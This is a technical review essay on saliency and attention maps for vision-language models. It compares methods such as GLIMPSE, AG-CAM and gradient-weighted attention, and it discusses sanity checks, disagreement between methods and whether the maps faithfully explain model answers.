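| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

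The peak score is how many standard deviations a map is above its own average at the places where people looked most. The deletion and insertion scores are the average confidence over the first 30 per cent of patches.

GLIMPSE beats every other computed map in the table. The results don't suggest that the older maps failed simply because they ignored gradients, since the rules of Chefer and colleagues use gradients and, over all layers, did worse than plain averaged attention on every measure. The choice of layers made most of the difference. When Shen removed the depth weighting from GLIMPSE, its rank correlation with human attention dropped from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen chose that weighting by hand and reports the settings that scored best, so the agreement with human attention is partly due to tuning.

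Supporters of this view agree more on how to test a map than on how to make one, and some don't use gradients. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) study charts, as Dong and Crisan did with AG-CAM, but they map each token of the answer instead of each word of the question. They combine the attention to the image tokens across all heads and layers and trace it back to the image encoder's patches. They report that a deletion test validates the causal faithfulness of the resulting maps. In Shen's tests, a similar average of raw attention did better on deletion than Grad-CAM or rollout, but worse than GLIMPSE.

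In the last row of the table, human attention maps beat GLIMPSE on both deletion and insertion, although the people who made them knew nothing about Qwen2.5-VL. Shen treats human attention as an approximation to an ideal explanation and takes GLIMPSE's closeness to it as a good sign. The scores suggest that the model's confidence depended on regions that people also need. But since people can score well without access to the model, a good score doesn't show that a method has traced the model's computation.

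### Agreement with people

*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) notes that attention weights can shift without much effect on the output, so a map based on them may be plausible, which is what agreement with VQA-HAT measures, but only weakly faithful.

Shen accepts this and also argues that a map that disagrees with people may still be faithful. When asked what type of tennis court a photograph shows, the model correctly answers clay. People had looked at the player, but GLIMPSE highlights the orange surface and the lines, which are arguably better evidence. This is a fair defence of the map, but it also weakens the case for using human attention as a benchmark, because a faithful map's score could depend on whether the model uses the same cues as people.

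The score also varies widely with the method. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports rank correlations of about −0.20 on VQA-HAT for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, and concludes that the regions these models focus on can differ greatly from those people choose. Shen attributes this result to the method, which searches for a small set of decisive pixels and may miss evidence spread over a larger area. GLIMPSE gives a correlation of +0.25, although Shen concedes that the models differ between the two tests and the questions may also differ.

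That reply seems right about the method, but it also applies to GLIMPSE. Removing one weighting moved GLIMPSE's correlation almost as far in the negative direction, with the model unchanged. If a researcher picks the method that agrees best with people, that agreement isn't independent evidence that the model relies on the regions people look at. A correlation of +0.25 is also still low compared with the 0.623 that *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (2018) lists for people on the same dataset.

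Schneider's *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (2026) gives this view better support. It applied seven map methods to CLIP, and its first part compared the maps with boxes drawn around figures and objects in two collections of artworks. On the larger set of concepts, CLIP Surgery, a method designed for CLIP, located 52.3 per cent of the boxes, while Grad-CAM located 26.8 per cent. CLIP Surgery located 74.9 per cent of large objects but only 20.7 per cent of small ones.

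In the second part, 33 participants marked the regions of a painting they considered relevant to a concept, such as "snake" or "bridge". They then ranked the seven maps by how well these matched their own marks. CLIP Surgery and LeGrad, another recent method, ranked near the top in both parts, and Grad-CAM and its close relatives ranked near the bottom. The way a map is made therefore matters, and the participants' rankings broadly agree with those based on boxes. However, LeGrad ran on a different version of CLIP from the other six, so its rank may partly reflect the network.

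Agreement among the participants depended on the concept. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve* and 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet, but low for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. A map that highlighted those women would have matched the participants' marks better than a map that correctly highlighted Mary.

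Schneider warns that a legible map can be deceptive, because a map can be easy to read without making the model transparent. Both parts of the study measured which regions the maps highlighted, but neither tested whether CLIP's score depended on those regions. The results are good evidence that some methods produce more plausible maps than others, but they don't show whether the maps are faithful to the model.

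### Cropping an image by the model's own map

Some supporters judge a map by whether it helps the model. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, first observed that models often fail on small details. On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.7 per cent of questions correctly when the relevant text took up at least a twentieth of the image, but 39.4 per cent when it took up less than a two-hundredth. Supplying an enlarged crop of the right region, chosen using human annotations, raised the second figure to 70.0 per cent.

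The model might have failed to find the small text, or found it and failed to read it. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention each part of the image receives from the position where the answer begins. They divided this by the attention the same part receives when the instruction is "Write a general description of the image." This reduces the influence of patches that draw attention whatever the question. In most layers of the four models they examined, the region with the answer received more relative attention than an average region of the same size. The effect was about as strong when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

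They then use the model's own map to choose the crop. They slide a window over the map to find the position with the highest total, repeat this with windows of several sizes, and keep the one that stands out most from its surroundings. The model receives the enlarged crop along with the original image and answers again.

Crops based on relative attention raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8 to 55.2 per cent, and crops based on gradient-weighted attention raised it to 56.1 per cent. With crops from separate image models, including two built to detect or outline objects, accuracy reached at most 49.4 per cent. InstructBLIP, an older model, improved from 33.5 to 45.7 per cent with gradient-weighted attention. On V*, a set of questions about details in very large images, relative attention raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4 to 62.3 per cent. Most of that gain depended on computing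 the map block by block, since accuracy reached 47.6 per cent without this step.

Averaging the maps over all layers instead of choosing one good layer changed accuracy on TextVQA by about one point or less, whereas layer weighting had a large effect in GLIMPSE. Cropping requires only a roughly correct location, so it can tolerate errors that would spoil a detailed comparison with human attention.

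These gains don't depend on anyone finding the maps convincing, and they would have been smaller if the maps had no relation to the evidence. The experiment shows that the highlighted region contained the evidence and that a second, larger view of it improved the answer, but not that the first answer relied on that region. In many of the corrected cases, the model had presumably attended to the right text and still misread it. The method also helps less with counting and with relations between objects, where the evidence may lie in several places that a single crop can't cover.

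### Predicting invented content

*Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, uses gradient-weighted attention to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the image doesn't support. Its measure, LVLMs-Saliency, takes the absolute value of negative products of attention and gradient instead of discarding them, then averages over the heads and rescales each layer.

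In an example from Qwen2-VL-7B, the raw attention looks much the same for a correct word, "wallpaper", and a hallucinated one, "blue". The gradient-weighted version shows strong links between "wallpaper" and the words the model has just written, but these links almost vanish for "blue". Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5.

They based two interventions on the pattern. The first computes the saliency of each candidate for the next word and rejects any whose links to earlier output are much weaker than those of recent words. The second slightly strengthens the attention from each new word to the words just before it, and uses no gradients. On a test for invented objects in captions, using both interventions reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with at least one such object from 48.0 to 35.6 per cent. Rejection alone reduced it to 36.5 per cent and strengthening alone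 to 38.4. For Qwen2-VL-7B, both together reduced it from 25.0 to 19.3 per cent.

Not every model improved. In the 13-billion-parameter version of InternVL, the share of captions with an invented object fell only from 45.4 to 45.2 per cent, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 12.7 to 14.0 per cent. Too much strengthening also reduced accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the attention to recent words in LLaVA-1.5, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects fell from 84.0 per cent without intervention to 57.8 per cent.

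Zhang and colleagues claim a direct causal link between low saliency and hallucination, but in their conclusion they write only that the two frequently correlate. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Rejecting words with low saliency can reduce errors even if low saliency is only a symptom. Strengthening attention is a real intervention, but it changes the attention weights directly and would work the same way without a saliency score.

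This measure scores how strongly a new word depends on earlier words of the answer, not on regions of the image. It is good evidence that gradients can reveal something raw attention misses, but it doesn't show that the model based an answer on the region a heat map marks in red. A word could even depend strongly on the preceding text because it is the obvious continuation, whether or not the image supports it.

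### Rewarding good maps during training

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, go further and train a model to produce well-placed maps. They needed a method fast enough to run during training, so they avoided gradients. The score of an output token is partly a sum of contributions that each earlier token makes through attention. For image token *p*, the contribution is

*c*_p = Σ_l Σ_h *a*_p *W*_o*W*_v*h*_p*E*

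summed over layers *l* and heads *h*. Here *a*_p is the attention weight, *h*_p the image token's hidden state, and *W*_v and *W*_o the matrices that turn this state into what the head passes on. *E* converts the result into a contribution to the output token's logit. Unlike an attention map, this one takes account of the content of the image token. It leaves out indirect routes through other tokens. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, Gong and colleagues replace the attention weight with a product of two, one from the reasoning to the image and one from the answer to the reasoning.

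They concede that the maps may be less faithful than those from slower methods, but the maps did well in deletion tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After the top 30 per cent of pixels were removed from photographs, the model's scaled confidence in its caption was 50.3 per cent, against 58.5 per cent for rollout and 73.5 per cent for raw attention (lower is better). Surprisingly, rollout did better than raw attention here, though it did far worse in Shen's tests. The tests differ in model size, images and scoring, but if such differences can reverse the order of two standard methods, a good result in one set-up is limited evidence for a method in general.

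Gong and colleagues trained on 8,080 questions, each with a box around the relevant part of its image. The model generates eight responses to each question, and the algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the format is right, and how much of the saliency falls inside the box. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3 to 30.1 per cent. Similar training without the saliency reward reached 25.3 per cent, so a good part of the increase came from learning to answer correctly.

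The saliency reward also improved accuracy modestly, adding 1.5 per cent to the average over nine benchmarks. On questions about charts, the fully trained model scored 88.2, compared with 84.0 for the original and 87.2 after a first stage of training on worked examples. On MMBench, a general test, it scored 81.8, slightly below the original's 82.8.

When training rewards saliency inside the boxes, a higher share there shows mainly that the training achieved its target, so the map is less useful as evidence of what the model relied on. Training can raise the reward by making the answer depend more on the boxed region. It can also do so by changing the attention weights and value vectors used to compute the map, while the answer still gets its information through routes the map leaves out. Gong and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that indirect routes matter little, but that research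 did not examine models trained to score well on this map. Their deletion tests used Qwen2.5-VL-3B before the saliency training, so they can't settle whether the maps remained faithful afterwards.

Gong and colleagues trained one version of their model with the saliency reward alone, and its average accuracy was only 0.6 per cent below that of the full method. It is hard to see why rewarding the map would produce such an accurate model if the map had nothing to do with how the model answers.

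Earlier work shows why this answer may not be enough. *Taking a HINT* (2019) describes training models to give importance to regions that people had marked. On VQA-CP, a dataset in which the usual answers differ between training and testing, human attention maps for 1.5 per cent of the data improved performance by 5 per cent. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports similar gains from the same kind of training with randomly chosen regions, even when the regions changed on every pass through the data. The human markings therefore could not have been the reason for the gains, though the natural explanation had been that the model had learned to look in the right places.

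Those models were smaller and had a different design, so the result may not carry over. Saliency-R1 could easily be checked the same way, by moving the boxes to random places and repeating the training. If accuracy rose as much as before, the gain would have little to do with focusing the model on the right part of the image.

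## The view that reading a map is a matter of judgement

Dong and Crisan use saliency maps as evidence about how models handle charts, but they claim less for the maps than Shen or Gong and colleagues do. They write that interpreting the maps "can be more of an art than a science", but that this is "not a fatal flaw", because a researcher can study the maps alongside a model's accuracy and its own explanation of its answer. On this view, two careful people can disagree about what a map shows even when it is correctly computed and useful.

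Dong and Crisan presented their study in November 2025 at IEEE VIS, a data visualisation conference. Their examples make it possible to distinguish what a map contains from what its readers add.

### Six models and twelve questions

The study uses the mini-VLAT, a twelve-question version of a 53-question test of how well people read charts. Dong and Crisan computed AG-CAM maps for four open models: ChartGemma, LLaVA-1.5 and two sizes of Janus-Pro, which builds on DeepSeek's language models. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only for accuracy, because computing the maps requires access to a model's attention weights and gradients.

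The models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from the test's options. A number counted as correct if it was within 2 of the true value. Answers vary from run to run, so each score is an average over ten runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the questions and the mean for all twelve.

| Model | Q1 | Q4 | Q5 | Q8 | Q10 | Q12 | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
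| ChartGemma (3 billion parameters) | 100 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 58 |
| Janus-Pro (7 billion) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Janus-Pro (1 billion) | 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 33 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 70 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

All six models are old, so their scores matter mainly as background to the maps. The scores don't quite support describing ChartGemma as on par with much larger closed models. It was the best of the four open models and beat Gemini on question 4, but its mean score was 20 points below Gemini's and 35 below GPT-4o's.

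The test and its answers are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Dong and Crisan argue that their maps reduce this problem, because a model that had memorised an answer would not identify the right part of the chart. But a model can attend to Japan's bar and still give a number it remembers. The maps can rule out memorisation only if one already knows that a highlighted bar means the model read it.

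### Choosing the map

Dong and Crisan asked ChartGemma several questions, including one about a pie chart, "What is the approximate global smartphone market share of Samsung?" They show separate maps for layers 9, 11, 13 and 15. In layer 9, the map for "approximate" highlights what they call the pie's diameter, apparently meaning its outline. In layer 11, that highlight is gone and the chart's text stands out more. By layer 13, the model seems to have located Samsung's wedge.

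A reader might conclude from the first of these maps alone that the model surveys the whole pie, or from the last alone that it goes straight to the right wedge. Dong and Crisan interpret the maps together as showing a model that builds its reasoning over several layers. The layers do run in that order, but the study doesn't show that the wedge highlighted in layer 13 depends on the outline highlighted in layer 9.

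This comparison replaces the softmax with the sigmoid to show a fuller range of what the model attends to. The faint outline in layer 9 could therefore be something that the softmax hides or some of the noise that the sigmoid adds on charts.

They also found that layer 13 generally gave the clearest examples of spatial reasoning related to ChartGemma's final answer. This is a sensible reason to look at layer 13 in the next chart, but a weaker reason to say that the model's maps agree with its answers, since layer 13 stood out partly because its maps agreed with the answer.

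The choice of map also affects the comparison with people. Nobre and colleagues had earlier asked people to sketch on charts while answering similar questions. Dong and Crisan compared these sketches with ChartGemma's maps and found reasonable agreement about which regions mattered, though people used the legend more consistently and traced the shapes of areas better. But each person's sketch covers the whole task, whereas ChartGemma produces a map for every word in every layer. For the Samsung question, the ten words and the question mark give 44 maps in just the four layers shown. Dong and Crisan had to select one representative map for each comparison, and they give no rule for selecting it. The sketches varied too, since people used different strategies and some focused on the wrong things.

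The range of possible maps is just as wide for better-known methods. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* counts well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps that one ordinary image classifier can produce for one photograph of a terrier. Some highlight the dog, some its surroundings, and some look almost like the inverse of the dog. Researchers could choose the most convincing map without intending to mislead anyone, and their readers would have no way of knowing that there were others.

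The same audit examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers, 54 of them to vision-language models. Only 26 justified their version of the method or cited earlier work that did. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and those methods don't specify what to compute in a transformer. The sample comes from a limited set of conferences and journals, but it suggests that readers often can't tell which version of the method produced the map they are looking at.

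### Naming what it shows

After choosing a map, the reader has to describe the highlighted region in words. Dong and Crisan ask why the map for "approximate" emphasises the pie's outline, while the map for the question mark emphasises both the outline and Samsung's wedge, and write, "There isn't a clear answer." They noticed that the maps for words that imply a calculation, such as "approximate" and "average", sometimes highlighted a chart's overall structure, even in Janus and LLaVA, but they had too few examples to conclude anything.

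They suggest that the question mark may have gathered information from the other words because it comes near the end of the question. This would make sense under LLaVA's causal mask, but ChartGemma has no such mask within the question, so the question mark gains nothing from its position. The language model inside ChartGemma may have learned to use late tokens this way during its earlier training, but the map can't show that.

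The marker for the beginning of the text raises a similar problem. In ChartGemma, the marker's map often highlights axes, labels and the general shape of the data. Dong and Crisan call the axes a logical place to begin reasoning about a chart. A person may well start there, but a transformer processes all the input tokens together, layer by layer, so the marker's position at the start of the text doesn't mean that the model deals with the axes first.

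They also say that ChartGemma's maps contradict earlier research suggesting that such models may not understand the angles in pie charts. The maps do seem to trace the two straight edges and the arc of Samsung's wedge. But the earlier research tested the answers of different models (Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini), and tracing a wedge's edges isn't the same as estimating its angle. The highlighted pixels would fit a model that detects the boundary between two colours as well as one that understands the wedge.

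Changing one word of the question made the naming even harder. Dong and Crisan asked ChartGemma whether the trends in a line chart, an area chart and a stacked area chart were increasing or decreasing. In all three, the map for "increasing" highlighted rising parts of the data, and the map for "decreasing" highlighted falling parts. When they replaced the words with "rising" and "falling", the maps for "rising" still matched the upward parts, except in the area chart, but the maps for "falling" no longer matched the downward parts.

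Dong and Crisan take this change in highlighting as a sign that the model's reasoning is sensitive to wording. It may be, but a map of a single layer would look the same if the model made the connection for "falling" in another layer. Showing that the reasoning changed requires further evidence.

### Inferring a step of reasoning

In one example, ChartGemma is given a bubble chart and asked, "Which city's metro system has the largest number of stations?" Its saliency map highlights Shanghai, the correct answer, most strongly, but the model answers "Beijing". Dong and Crisan conclude that the model identified the right part of the chart and that its error came from something else.

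That may be what happened, but the map might also be unfaithful, with the answer depending on regions it doesn't highlight. Alternatively, the map could correctly show which regions affect the quantity AG-CAM measures but reveal little about the answer. AG-CAM takes the gradient of the sum of the highest scores at all input positions, and this sum hardly reflects the choice between "Shanghai" and "Beijing". If the map had highlighted Beijing instead, readers would have said that the model picked the wrong bubble. Since a reasonable explanation could be found for either map, the map is weak evidence for the explanation given.

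The study classifies errors using similar inferences. When asked for the cost of peanuts in Seoul, ChartGemma appears to find Seoul's bar and the segment for peanuts, but gives the wrong value. Dong and Crisan call this an extraction error, meaning that the model found the right place but failed to retrieve the value. In a question about the popularity of girls' names, the map also highlights the relevant areas and the answer is wrong, and they suggest that the model may have had difficulty calculating a ratio. In both cases they infer which step failed from a well-placed map and a wrong answer, without measuring the step itself. Dong and Crisan present the categories as qualitative observations, and they are useful as a list of things to test.

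They come closer to a test when they change the input for a question about a line chart of oil prices. The question was how much the price rose from April to August 2020. They added instructions to find the April price, then the August price, and to subtract. The map then showed the two months as more important, and the answer became correct. However, the new instructions name April and August again, so one would expect more attention to those months whether or not it helped with the subtraction. The instructions could have improved the map and the answer separately.

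### The source of the remark about art

When Dong and Crisan return to the idea that interpretation is more art than science, they credit it to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). That paper argues that a map's appearance is a poor guide to whether the map depends on the model at all, and proposes two tests for this dependence, but it doesn't call interpretation an art.

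In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights it had learned in training (not its attention weights) with random numbers, and computed the map again. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and also one layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels. It could only guess the labels of new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps explain how images relate to their labels, they should differ between the two networks.

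All the tests used image classifiers, including a large convolutional network and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, failed despite producing sharp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, also failed. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray of a child's hand, using a trained network and a completely random one, and the two maps were almost indistinguishable.

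For two other methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar while moving from a blank image to the real one. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, the outline of a bird remained visible in these maps, but the signs changed, so that pixels that had counted for the class often counted against it. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the comparison included signs, but stayed much higher when it ignored them.

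The bird stays visible because the map multiplies each gradient by its pixel's value. Suppose three pixels have the values 0, 0 and 5. Whatever gradients a random network assigns to them, the first two products are zero and only the third can stand out. The map therefore shows where the image is bright even if the network has learned nothing. A reader who expects the model to rely on the bird sees a bird in the map and takes it as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues compared several maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model, and found them strikingly similar.

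This matters for ChartGemma's pie chart because the outline of a pie and the sides of a wedge are edges. Dong and Crisan report neither randomisation test for AG-CAM. Grad-CAM's success on convolutional networks doesn't show that AG-CAM would pass, because AG-CAM is a different calculation on a different kind of model. ChartGemma's weights are public, so one could randomise its layers and see whether the map for "approximate" still highlights the outline.

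### What passing the tests means

Passing both tests doesn't show that a map is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still give its users no useful information. A map that changed at random whenever the weights changed would easily pass the first test.

Failing the weight test is also less decisive than it seemed in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's results depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a good map and an edge detector may both highlight the object, so a trained and a random network can give similar maps. The researchers instead combined two objects in one image, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each network's maps highlighted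 the object it was trained to name and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

The verdict can also depend on the measure of similarity. Even in the original experiments, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar as those of the two failing methods on one measure of visual structure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues (2023) to explain such results. When researchers randomise a network from the output backwards, the early layers still pass on much of the image's structure, which can keep similarity scores deceptively high.

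Two measures of the similarity between maps can give very different results, as a recent experiment on a vision transformer shows. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, after complete randomisation, the map produced by the model itself had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means that the two maps are proportional. The top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, against 0.10 expected by chance. This can happen when most values in the maps are nearly the same. For example, the maps (1.1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but their highest values are in different patches.

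Researchers still use the weight test on image classifiers. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, applied it to Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. For Grad-CAM, the rank correlation between the original and new maps was 0.39 after the last layer was randomised, and fell to between 0.15 and 0.18 after the middle and early layers were randomised too. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, still had a correlation of 0.81 after the two parts nearest the output were randomised. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when they shuffled the labels. The two SmoothGrad results come from different tests and networks, so we can't assume that a method will behave the same way in another setting.

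No one appears to have published a repetition of Adebayo's two tests on a vision-language model that answers questions. The closest study is *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), which examines heat maps from medical vision-language models on chest X-rays. It compares each map with boxes around the relevant area and with control boxes placed elsewhere, checks it against radiologists' outlines, and tests whether covering highlighted patches of the image affects the answer more than covering other patches. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these checks. Image classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all of them, so the checks can be passed.

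### When methods disagree

A researcher who doesn't trust one map may check it against another made by a different method, but the two often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

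Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods, four of which use gradients. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, change parts of the input many times and estimate each part's importance from the model's outputs. The models classified defendants in criminal cases, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. None was a vision-language model, and none of the methods used attention weights.

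On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their eleven most important words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the regions being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments, such as the area covered by an object, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. Most vision-language maps score patches, which are larger than pixels but smaller than segments, so we can't predict their agreement from either figure.

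Two methods can produce different maps without either being wrong. A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, while gradient-times-input estimates how much the pixel contributes. A pixel with a value of zero can have a large gradient and still contribute nothing. This becomes a problem when both maps are labelled "importance" and someone has to decide which one shows what the model used.

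Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for predictions about criminal defendants to see how people choose between them. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one explanation or say that it depended. Their main reasons for choosing were that one method was better in general, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer (33 per cent of cases), that one explanation fitted their intuition better (32 per cent), and that LIME or KernelSHAP suited tabular data (23 per cent). Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient-times-input in 7 per cent.

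The study's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. It comes from only 14 people who had faced the problem in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but notably few people mentioned a test.

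Dong and Crisan also relied partly on judgement when they chose the softmax and the sum over layers for AG-CAM, since their reasons depend on what they expected a good map to look like. This is normal in exploratory research, but it means that when a map resembles a sensible reading of the chart, it does so partly because of their choices.

A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), treats the amount of disagreement between methods as something developers can control, by training models so that the methods agree. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting maps, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful. Krishna and colleagues found that some pairs of gradient methods consistently agreed while others consistently disagreed, which suggests that agreement can come from similar mathematics.

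No one seems to have directly repeated Krishna and colleagues' study on vision-language models either. Shen's comparison of GLIMPSE with older methods shows that the choice of method matters for these models, since maps of the same model ranged from a negative to a positive correlation with human attention. But Shen measured how well each map agreed with people, not how well the maps agreed with each other or how researchers would choose between them.

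### What readers bring to the map

Experiments suggest that saliency maps can make readers confident without giving them the right information. In one experiment, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at images and saliency maps from classifiers and judged which of two concepts had more influence on the classifier's output. The researchers knew the approximate answer because of how they had trained the classifiers. People chose the right concept 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

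That was one task with older classifiers, and results vary across studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classifiers. Some found that maps helped people, but more found no effect, and it was not unusual for maps to make performance worse. People tended to take a map as a sign that the system was right and to agree with its prediction even when it was wrong. They also misread which features had mattered.

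*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of maps over text, uses the term "explanation confirmation bias" for the tendency to rate an explanation highly because it matches one's expectations. The researchers noticed this bias in themselves while preparing the study. They considered a map good when it highlighted the words they would have chosen.

Dong and Crisan reason in a similar way at one point. All four open models connect words in the question with the same words in the chart, such as "Japan" on the axis. Dong and Crisan call this unsurprising, since such models can read text, and say it verifies that the maps show the expected associations. A map that missed such an obvious connection would be suspect, so the check has some value. But it gives much less support to the reading of "approximate", because nobody knew beforehand what the maps should show for that word.

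### From a reading to a test

Dong and Crisan respond to these difficulties by treating maps as one source of evidence among several. That helps if the other sources can contradict the map. Accuracy rarely can, because readers take a well-placed map as a sign of good reasoning when the answer is correct and blame a later step when it is wrong. Asking the model to explain itself adds another account that may be plausible but unfaithful.

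A stricter version of the same view came from research on programs that learn to play video games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about such a program. All 46 treated the highlighted area as what the program was focusing on, and 40 also inferred what it had learned or how it made decisions. Only three had further experimental evidence. One claim was that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

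They propose that researchers write such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, which means the program has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. One can then change the objects and check whether the map changes as the claim predicts. Their example is Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can destroy the bricks from behind. A map that highlights the tunnel seems to show that the program has learned to aim at it.

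If the program had learned a general rule about tunnels, the map should also highlight a tunnel in another place. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall from left to right in one version, and the wall, ball and paddle in another. The new tunnel did not stand out in the same way in either version, so either the program had not learned the rule or the map did not show it. They conclude that saliency maps are better for finding hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

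Dong and Crisan ran a similar experiment when they replaced "decreasing" with "falling", which changed the input but not its meaning. The map for "decreasing" suggested that ChartGemma connects words for decline with the downward parts of a chart. By the standard of Atrey and colleagues, that claim implied a prediction about "falling", which turned out to be wrong. Dong and Crisan still claimed that the model reasons about meaning, but added that it is sensitive to wording.

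## The view that the maps are not explanations

Some researchers doubt that a better method or a more careful reader can turn a saliency map into an explanation. An attention map records where a token took information from, and a gradient records how steeply a score rises or falls at one point. On this view, neither is a reason for the answer. One reason for the answer "40" would be that the top of Japan's bar is level with the 40 mark on the axis. A red patch on the bar is consistent with that reason, but it is equally consistent with the model having used the bar's colour.

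Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who wants models that people can understand directly, wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), "Saliency does not explain anything except where the network is looking." Her example is an image that a network might label as a dog or a musical instrument. The maps for the two labels look alike because saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class. Someone who sees only the map for the correct label will take it as support for the model, without knowing that the wrong label has a similar map.

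*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, part of the trace of each heartbeat. The network may have used the wave's height, its shape or the length of the interval that ends with it. In vision-language models, *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases where the attention map covers the right region but the text gives that region a wrong attribute.

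This argument alone doesn't rule out that the maps show where the relevant information was, but critics dispute that too, on other grounds.

### Different attention, same prediction

The dispute over attention began in 2019 with text models that transformers have since replaced. In these models, a recurrent network read the text word by word in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word that also reflected the words around it. A single attention layer then combined these hidden states, and the classifier used only the result. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map over the words.

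Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if an attention heat map explains a prediction, a very different heat map should produce a different prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, close to the most negative possible. They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same score. When they shuffled the original weights at random, the median change in the score was 0.006.

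For each text, they then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. For many texts, they found weights whose difference from the originals was close to 0.69, the maximum on their measure. An exception was a model used to detect diabetes from hospital records. When it detected the disease, changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because the prediction depended on a few telling words.

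Different weights can give the same result. If two hidden states would each give a score of 2 on their own, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A recurrent network can easily produce such states because it spreads information from one word over many positions.

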